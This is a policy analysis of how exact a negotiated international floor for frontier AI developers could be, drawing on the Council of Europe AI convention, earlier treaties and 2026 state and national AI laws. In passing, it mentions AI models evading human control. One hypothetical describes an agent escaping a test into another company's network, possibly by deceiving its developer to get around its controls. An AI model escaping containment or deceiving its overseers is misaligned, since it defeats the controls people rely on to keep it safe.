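The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to protecting the ozone layer but set no limits on any chemical. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. Governments could set exact limits because a small number of companies produced the gases, officials could count the tonnes, and the industry expected to develop substitutes.

Duties differed between countries. Developing countries that used little of the gases could delay the cuts by ten years, and from 1990 a fund helped to pay their costs. China and India joined after governments agreed to create the fund. Gilligan uses the protocol as an example of an agreement in which states set different policies, since each country could still emit a different amount. That is a slight stretch, because the richer countries all accepted the same percentage cuts, but the longer deadlines for poorer countries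 are a good example of different policies.

The protocol also penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade in the gases with them. It could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption in 1986. A government could therefore accept strict limits without fearing that its main competitors would ignore them. According to Gilligan, the first 29 states and the European Community accounted for 82% of consumption. The AI convention has no similar condition, so five ratifications will bring it into force even if none of the parties is home to a major AI developer.

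The ozone treaties are also easier to tighten than the AI convention. Hovi and Sprinz note that a three-quarters majority can adopt an amendment to the Vienna Convention as a last resort, and that two thirds of the Montreal Protocol's parties can speed up its cuts if they meet certain conditions. Under the AI convention, one reluctant party can block such changes, which makes it harder to move from a general treaty to exact rules.

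#### The tobacco convention

The tobacco convention is the closest of the three to a treaty on AI companies, because it regulates firms that sell a lawful product and have influence in their home countries. American negotiators asked for a right to make reservations. The other governments refused, and the final text forbids reservations. The United States signed in 2004, but no president has asked the Senate to approve the treaty.

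The negotiators therefore kept some exact duties and lost the United States, which has the best-known tobacco companies. Nearly every other country still joined, including China, Japan and Germany. Losing the United States mattered less than it might have, because a cigarette company must follow the law wherever it sells. An American company, for example, has to print the required warnings on packets it sells in France.

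The same is true of AI companies that sell in Europe. But a health warning protects the person who buys the packet, whereas a dangerous AI model that escapes from a laboratory in a country outside the treaty can harm people in countries that have joined.

Parts of the tobacco convention are inexact. Its article on taxes mostly lets states decide what is appropriate, and its advertising ban makes an exception for countries whose constitutions do not allow a ban, though they must still restrict advertising as far as they can. That exception is narrower than the AI convention's clause on companies, because it applies only to countries with a constitutional obstacle, while any party to the AI convention can choose "other appropriate measures".

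#### Why these treaties could be exact

Governments knew more about the subjects of the tobacco and cybercrime treaties than they did about AI. By 2003 they had decades of evidence on smoking, and in 2001 most agreed that hacking should be a crime. In 2022 they had little experience of regulating AI and no agreed way to measure whether a system was safe or fair, which made exact safety requirements hard to write.

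The lack of a measure does not explain the loss of the bans or the right to human review. A government can promise that a person will check a decision without measuring anything. Negotiators could also have given reluctant states a delay or an exception for these duties, as the other treaties did.

These three treaties are among the more successful ones, so they show that a treaty can have both wide membership and exact duties, but not how often this happens.

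### How much the observer states changed

As Stoyanova notes, the influence of individual states is hard to document, so the table gives judgments based on written comments, interviews and press reports.

| Change | Observer states | European governments and institutions | Part played by observer states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to cover companies became a choice | United States proposed the opt-in; Canada, Japan and Israel supported it | United Kingdom supported it; many EU governments put breadth first | Large |
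| Bans removed | Japan objected | Malta and Sweden raised doubts | Uncertain, probably shared |
| Risk assessment method became voluntary | Japan objected | Sweden and Slovakia raised concerns; the chair wanted to finish on time | Small |
| Human review and legal liability removed | Japan objected | No clear record | Uncertain |
| Safety requirements became optional | Japan had objected in 2022 | No clear record | Uncertain, probably significant |
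| Whistleblower protection removed | No clear record | Commission supported protection | Uncertain |
| National security exempted | United States wanted to cover it | EU governments insisted on the exemption | Small |
| Most research exempted | Officials broadly resisted strict rules | Officials broadly resisted strict rules | Shared |

The clause on companies would probably have been stricter without the observer states. The AI Act binds companies, the Commission wanted to include them by default, and the United Kingdom would have lost its strongest allies. The treaty would likely have covered all companies, perhaps with an opt-out for the United Kingdom.

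For other duties, the AI Act is indirect evidence of who objected. EU governments had little reason to oppose a treaty duty that they were about to accept in the Act. Since the Act requires high-risk systems to be robust and secure, the pressure to make safety requirements optional probably came from outside the EU, either from observer states or from Council of Europe members such as the United Kingdom. This reasoning is weaker for the ban on social scoring, which had disappeared from the treaty draft by January 2023, when the Act was still a bill.

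Legal liability is different because the Act does not settle who must pay for harm. EU governments could therefore have had their own reasons to drop liability from the convention.

One weakness in this reasoning is that EU negotiators might have preferred a general article even on a subject the Act covers, because two detailed texts could conflict. If the treaty and the Act defined "robustness" differently, a company in Germany might have to meet both definitions. A vague treaty avoids this problem, and the Commission cared a great deal about avoiding conflicts with the Act.

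### What a stricter European treaty would have added

A treaty based closely on the June 2022 draft would have given people in the EU some protections that the AI Act does not. The draft's ban on biometric identification applied to public authorities generally, while the Act lets police use live facial recognition in public places for certain serious cases. The draft's right to human review was broader than the rights in EU law, such as the right to human intervention in certain fully automated decisions. The draft's duty to ensure legal liability would also have gone beyond the Act.

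A treaty would have made these protections harder to remove. EU legislators can amend the Act on their own, but they would have needed the other parties' consent to weaken the treaty, unless the EU left it.

For frontier AI developers, the draft would have added much less. It required "all necessary" measures against significant risks, but it set no threshold for advanced models and did not specify how to evaluate them. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. It requires developers of models that pose such risks to evaluate the models and report serious incidents.

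The EU probably would not have agreed to the stricter duties even if no observer state had taken part. The Commission was reluctant to go far beyond the Act, and several EU governments had objected to parts of the first draft. A more realistic European treaty would have resembled a short version of the Act and added little inside the EU.

Its main effect would have been in the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, but many of these have other reasons to follow EU law. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein normally adopt the EU's rules for its single market. Nine more, including Ukraine, Moldova, Serbia and Türkiye, are EU candidates and would have to adopt the Act before joining, although some may never join. The remaining seven are Andorra, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Monaco, San Marino, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

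Of these seven, the United Kingdom has by far the largest AI industry, including Google DeepMind's headquarters, and its government was the one in Europe most clearly opposed to a treaty that bound companies. A stricter treaty might therefore have lost the additional country where it could have made the most difference to frontier AI developers.

This helps explain why European governments cared so much about wide participation. In its proposal to ratify, the Commission emphasised that the convention could reach countries where the Act does not apply. Most of what the EU could gain from the treaty lay outside Europe. A strict treaty among Europeans would mainly have helped people in countries such as Switzerland and Armenia, and in candidate countries still years from joining the EU.

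## How specific a negotiated floor for frontier developers could be

The United States and the European Union accepted little in the convention beyond what their own laws already required or allowed. American officials agreed to duties covering federal agencies and their contractors but not other companies. The EU agreed to duties covering companies but not national security. Hoxtell found that officials were reluctant to accept binding duties on research if these went beyond their existing policies.

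This suggests that existing law may limit what a major power will accept in an AI treaty. If so, the best guide to a floor for frontier AI developers is the set of duties that the negotiating states already impose at home or are about to impose.

### Doubts about the hypothesis

The hypothesis is based on one treaty and fits that treaty imperfectly. The United States wanted the convention to cover national security, and no public document shows whether its existing rules for intelligence agencies would have met the duty it had in mind. Norway promised to apply the full chapters to companies before it had a general AI law, although it expected to adopt the AI Act as a member of the EU's single market.

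The hypothesis also predicts only a maximum. EU law bans social scoring and the convention does not, so the negotiators stopped short of what the EU could have accepted.

A government that dislikes regulating companies will avoid passing a law and resist a treaty for the same reason, so the lack of a domestic law may not cause the resistance. It probably did matter in the American case, because officials could not bind private developers without Congress. The British government could usually count on Parliament to pass the laws it wanted, so its resistance looks more like a choice. The distinction matters little for prediction, because a new statute either removes a legal obstacle or shows that a government has changed its mind, and either way the government should then accept more in a treaty.

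Governments have sometimes accepted treaty duties that went beyond their existing law. The ozone and tobacco treaties, for example, required many countries to pass new laws. AI may differ because governments are less sure what rules they want. Hoxtell cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators who act early know too little about a technology's effects, while those who wait find the technology harder to control. A government in that position has good reason to promise only what it already does. The hypothesis that governments will promise no more than that would fail if a major power accepted a treaty duty on developers that had no counterpart in its own law or in a bill close to passing.

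### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Under a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, developers set out how they will do this in a written safety framework, which they give to the EU's AI Office. Under the code, they publish a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

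California goes further on publication. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the state's law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that trains one and has annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control.

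The company must review its framework every year and publish any major change within 30 days, with a justification. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law and gave the state's financial regulator broad rulemaking powers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Accounts of the penalties differ. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the limit at $1 million per violation, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) gives $3 million for repeat violations.

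Illinois followed in July 2026 and became the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties on frameworks and audits start a year later, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm thinks the three states have created a national standard in practice, whereas Levi and colleagues call the state laws a patchwork. Both are partly right, because the framework duties are very similar but the reporting deadlines and audits differ. A developer that operates in all three states would have to meet the strictest version of each duty.

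No federal statute requires a developer to do any of this. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme giving the government early access to models for up to 30 days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The order rules out compulsory licensing, as Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. Officials finished the scheme in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

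South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is the closest equivalent outside the United States and the EU. If a system was trained with at least 10^26 operations and meets certain other criteria, its developer must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to a ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

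Japan's 2025 AI law requires companies to cooperate with government policy but contains no penalties. Canada's main AI bill lapsed in January 2025, leaving a voluntary code. The British government promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful models but has relied on testing that companies agree to.

China requires companies to complete security assessments and official filings before they offer generative AI services to the public, if those services could influence opinion. These rules deal mainly with content and do not cover models that a company has not offered to the public.

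| | Developers covered | Plan for severe risks | Incident reports | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Must assess and reduce risks; voluntary code adds a framework | Yes, without undue delay | Commission can evaluate models |
| California | Above 10^26; framework duty only with revenue above $500 million | Must publish and follow a framework | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | None required |
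| New York, from January 2027 | Largely the same | Largely the same | 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Largely the same | Largely the same, from January 2028 | 72 hours | Yearly audit, from January 2028 |
| United States, federal | None | Voluntary | None | Voluntary early access |
| South Korea | At least 10^26, with other criteria | Must assess and reduce risks | Must have a system for handling incidents | Ministry can investigate |
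| China | Certain services offered to the public | Security assessment, mainly of content | Must report illegal content | Regulators review filings |
| Japan | No specific group | Must cooperate with government policy | None | Government can investigate |
| United Kingdom and Canada | None | Voluntary | None | Voluntary |

### Where the duties overlap

No duty on frontier AI developers appears in all of these systems. The EU and the American states overlap most. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists obligations common to California, New York and parts of the AI Act, including risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reporting. South Korea shares the duty to assess and reduce risks.

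Two laws can impose the same duty but trigger it in different circumstances. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and enters another company's network, but hurts nobody. California requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The developer might still have to report the escape if the agent had deceived the developer to get around its controls, but not if the agent had simply found an open connection. The European Commission, by contrast, has said that the AI Act required OpenAI to report a test incident in May 2026. A treaty that required states to make developers report "serious incidents" would leave this difference in place.

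The American overlap is also mainly in state law, which is the wrong level of government for a treaty. The president cannot promise other countries that California will keep its law, and state laws give federal officials no authority over developers. State laws do help indirectly, because a company that already complies in California loses little if Congress adopts the same duty. If the hypothesis is right, the United States would accept a binding duty on developers only once federal legislation existed or was about to pass.

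### What Congress might add or remove

Congress could pass such legislation, and most proposals would also override state laws to some degree. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Trump administration then turned to the courts. After an executive order on national AI policy, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the developer xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, Pillsbury (2026) reports.

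In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked for three years any state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to Roll Call (2026), an accompanying document described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" because federal law would take over much of their content.

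After seven weeks of consultation, the sponsors produced a new bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Capitol Releases reports that it overrides less state law and is more precise about audits and reporting. It would require large developers to publish and follow a framework, and to hire an independent auditor every year. It also counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt, so it would probably cover an escaped test agent that California's law misses.

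Senate negotiators are working on a different bill. They want to give developers a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which relays a Reuters report. Developers could challenge a decision in court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had not published a text by mid-September. Until one of these bills becomes law, the state laws stand. California's law expressly gives way if federal law overrides it.

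A treaty floor would not settle this dispute. It would require a minimum from the United States as a whole, but Congress could still forbid individual states to demand more, so the treaty's minimum could become the most that California may require.

### One duty at four levels of detail

"Publish and follow a safety framework" is the best candidate for a shared duty, because California and New York have enacted it and the EU's code comes close. A treaty could state it in at least four ways:

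| Level | Wording |
|---|---|
| Principle | Each Party shall promote the safe development of advanced AI models. |
| General duty | Each Party shall adopt or maintain appropriate measures to ensure that developers of advanced AI models manage serious risks under a safety framework. |
| Defined duty | Each Party shall require by law that any company training a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it. |
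| Exact rule | As in the defined duty, and: The company shall publish its framework within 90 days of starting the training, and any change within 30 days. An independent auditor shall check each year whether the company has followed it, and shall send the full report to the regulator. The Party shall fine a company that breaks these rules at least 1% of its annual revenue. |

The principle would not require anyone to change their law. The other three levels would have different effects:

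| | General duty | Defined duty | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No change | Make publication of the framework compulsory | Also add yearly audits and a minimum fine |
| United States | Could cite state laws and voluntary testing | New federal law | New federal law |
| South Korea | Little or no change | Add publication | Also add audits and much larger fines |
| United Kingdom, Canada, Japan | Could cite voluntary codes and testing | New law | New law |
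| China | Could cite security assessments | New law | New law |

The general duty is the most specific version that every state in the table could accept without a new law. If the hypothesis is right, a floor negotiated among all of them today would resemble that duty. One state could meet such a floor with a licensing system and another with a letter from its three largest developers.

Federal legislation in the United States would change this prediction more than anything else. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the United States would require published frameworks and yearly audits. The EU and South Korea would then have to add a publication requirement to reach the defined duty, which is a small change for governments that already require risk assessments.

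Some gaps would remain even then. The defined duty covers "any company", but California's framework duty applies only above $500 million in revenue. The U.S. House of Representatives bill sets the revenue threshold at $50 million over three years and covers only companies that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI. A start-up that had raised several billion dollars but had no sales could train a frontier model without having to publish a framework under either text. Negotiators would have to close this gap or write the exemption into the treaty.

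The fine in the exact rule would be a much bigger step. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, 1% is $100 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have counted each day as a separate violation, so a company that ignored its framework for 100 days could have owed the same $100 million.

### How negotiators could weaken the exact rule

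Most of the changes that weakened the convention could turn the exact rule back into the general duty:

1. "Require by law" becomes "adopt or maintain legislative, administrative or other measures". The United Kingdom could then rely on voluntary agreements with developers.
2. The threshold of 10^26 operations moves to the explanatory report, and the article refers only to "advanced" models. Each state chooses its own number.
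3. "Where appropriate" appears before the sentence on auditors. This would probably be one of the first changes, because only Illinois has enacted a yearly audit and its duty starts in 2028.
4. States may apply the article or take "other appropriate measures" instead. In the convention this choice affected only companies. A floor is about nothing else, so the whole duty would become optional.
5. The treaty exempts models "not yet made available for use". A developer could then use a model internally for months without a framework that covered it.

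A government could reasonably support any one of these edits without wanting the others. Together, they would remove the computing threshold from the clause and make its deadlines and minimum fine binding only on states that chose to apply the article.

Something similar has happened in New York. Andrews, writing for the privacy association IAPP, reports that the final version of the state's law demanded less of developers than the text legislators had passed, after pressure from technology companies. The governor justified the change by saying that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The duties became clearer in some respects as they became lighter, so exact wording does not guarantee a demanding rule.

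California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework but mostly lets the developer decide what the framework requires. A developer that found one of its testing rules inconvenient could relax it, as long as it published the new version within 30 days and explained why. Akerman compares the similar Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose risks but leaves others to judge them. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements, which would make it harder for a developer to comply by publishing an empty framework.

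### Whether a floor could be more exact than the convention

A floor would have a much narrower subject than the convention. The Senate's bill, for example, would apply only to models with the most advanced capabilities. Stan reports that Reuters named only three American companies with such models: Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Negotiators could discuss a draft with every company it affected and find out what compliance would involve.

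The small number of companies can also make agreement harder. Each has more to lose than a typical firm covered by the convention, and can afford to lobby in every capital. A government may hesitate to accept a rule that falls almost entirely on one of its most valuable companies.

Existing practice weakens that objection for some duties. When California passed its law, the legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", though not all reported consistently. A company gains from a rule that makes its rivals do what it already does. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte argues that a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. A treaty could offer developers the same benefit across borders if governments accepted one another's rules.

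This argument works best for duties that burden companies little. A company can publish a framework without delaying a release, but an independent test before release may take weeks, during which a competitor could launch first. That helps explain why the Senate's negotiators disagreed about testing while states had already passed laws on frameworks. Given commercial rivalry, negotiators could therefore probably agree on an exact duty to publish but only a much vaguer duty to test.

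Supporters of a floor can answer that rivalry is a reason for exact rules. If Korean developers must wait 30 days for a test and American developers must wait for an "appropriate" period, South Korea cannot tell whether the United States is complying. An identical deadline removes the advantage of a shorter wait, but only if each government can check that the others enforce it, and governments may be unwilling to let foreigners examine their leading companies.

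Security concerns add to that reluctance. The American test of hacking abilities is classified, so officials could not easily share its results with a treaty body. A test that shows how a model breaks into power stations may also help an attacker. California handles a smaller version of this problem by letting developers remove sensitive passages from published documents if they describe and justify what they removed and keep the originals for five years. A treaty could require each national regulator to confirm that it holds the full documents, without requiring it to send them abroad. Other governments would then know that the documents exist, but would have to trust the regulator about their contents.

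China might accept a general duty, since its rules already require assessments. It would be less likely to let foreign auditors judge its developers, and the United States would be unlikely to allow this either. Leaving China out would make an exact text easier to write, but it would give American companies a reason to complain that the rule applied to them and not to their Chinese competitors. A government could reply that publishing a framework gives competitors little advantage, but this would be harder to argue about a power to block releases.

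A treaty normally needs a two-thirds majority in the US Senate, which is another reason for vague wording. But Congress can approve an international agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses. If Congress had already passed a law on frontier developers, the president could also make an agreement with other governments that required no more than that law. A floor could then be quite exact if it closely copied American legislation. Other governments would have to decide whether to accept those terms.

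### Treaty designs that could protect the detail

#### A technical annex

Negotiators could put thresholds and test methods in an annex that experts revise. The June 2022 draft of the AI convention reserved an appendix for its risk assessment method, which had to contain "clear, concrete and objective criteria". But the appendix was blank, so governments were being asked to accept duties that had not been fully written. Negotiators would need to finish an annex before states signed.

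An AI annex would also need a workable amendment procedure. Technical amendments to the main treaty on ship safety normally take effect unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. An AI annex could use a similar rule based on computing power instead of tonnage. This would give the states with the largest developers a strong say without giving any small party a veto.

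American legislators already accept part of this idea. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, and the U.S. House bill would have officials review its thresholds at least every two years. But those officials could only raise the computing threshold, so only Congress could lower it if dangerous models came to need less computing power. An international annex should allow thresholds to be raised or lowered.

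An annex keeps a rule from becoming outdated, but it does little to overcome a government's objection to the rule itself. A legislature may also be less willing to delegate to foreign experts than to its own officials.

#### A later protocol

Governments could instead agree on principles now and add exact duties in a later protocol. The preamble to the June 2022 draft anticipated "further binding or non-binding instruments" for particular sectors. This approach suits the existing-law hypothesis, because a protocol written in 2029 could draw on laws that do not yet exist. Its weakness is that nothing forces governments to write the protocol. The first treaty could set a date for starting talks and let any group of parties adopt a protocol among themselves without the consent of the rest.

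#### A small first group

A treaty among fewer states could start from more overlap between their laws. If Congress passed a law like the FRONTIER Act, the United States, the EU and South Korea could agree to require published frameworks and incident reports with modest changes to their laws. Including the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan would mean either persuading three more legislatures to adopt these requirements or accepting the general duty.

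The members could apply the rule to every company that sells a frontier model in their markets, including Chinese ones. The rule would not reach a Chinese developer that sold only at home, or one that did no business in a member state but put a model online for anyone to download. Without American legislation, the group would have little point, since it would leave out the home country of the developers that matter most.

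#### A default that includes companies

An opt-in for companies would make little sense in a floor, because a state that stayed silent would accept no duties. If reluctant governments needed flexibility, an opt-out would do less damage. The treaty could limit each opt-out to one named duty and make it expire after three years unless the government renewed it publicly. Canada, for example, could opt out of yearly audits but still require its developers to publish frameworks. The United States might still refuse to exempt its companies openly, as with the convention, and stay out.

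#### Duties that begin before release

Existing law offers more support than the convention for covering unreleased models. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally.

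A floor could therefore replace the convention's research exemption with a duty that starts when a developer's staff begin to use a model extensively. The EU might welcome this, since lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act covers models in internal use. China's rules leave them out, and other governments would again object that early duties discourage research. A threshold of 10^26 operations would answer part of that objection, because very few laboratories outside the large companies can afford that much computation.

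#### Accepting equivalent rules

The convention's wording is vague partly because of fears that a detailed treaty might conflict with the AI Act. A treaty could reduce this risk by counting compliance with a domestic law as compliance with the treaty, if the law is at least as strict. California's law already contains such a clause for incident reports. The state can designate a federal rule that is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then complies with state law too.

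A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly applied the idea across borders. It would treat a developer with a substantially similar safety protocol as complying with part of the bill if the developer agreed to follow the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act. If a treaty included such a clause, someone would have to decide which laws were equivalent. If each government decided for itself, governments would regain the discretion that exact wording was meant to remove.

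### Recent proposals for international agreements

Campaigners and researchers have proposed agreements that range from a single demand to a nearly complete treaty. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours that must never be allowed. It gave examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons, but left governments to define the limits and decide how to enforce them, which is partly why its supporters could agree on it.

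Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty" in March 2025. Developers above a computing threshold would face audits of their models, information security and internal governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could halt development if it found the risks unacceptable. Parts of the proposal now have counterparts in law, including the threshold and, in Illinois, the audits. American law does not include a power to halt development, though the Senate's draft would let the government block a release. No government has proposed giving such a power to an international network.

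The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, published a far stricter draft in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, subject those between 10^22 and 10^24 to monitoring, and require states to monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. These duties are more specific than those in any article of the convention.

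The limit in the institute's draft is a hundred times lower than the level above which California calls a model "frontier". California requires a company above that level to publish a framework, whereas the draft would forbid training such a model. If the existing-law hypothesis is right, governments would reject the draft, however clearly it is written, because it goes so far beyond their own laws. The institute might reply that the hypothesis describes governments that do not yet believe they are in danger, and that a serious accident could change what they are willing to accept.
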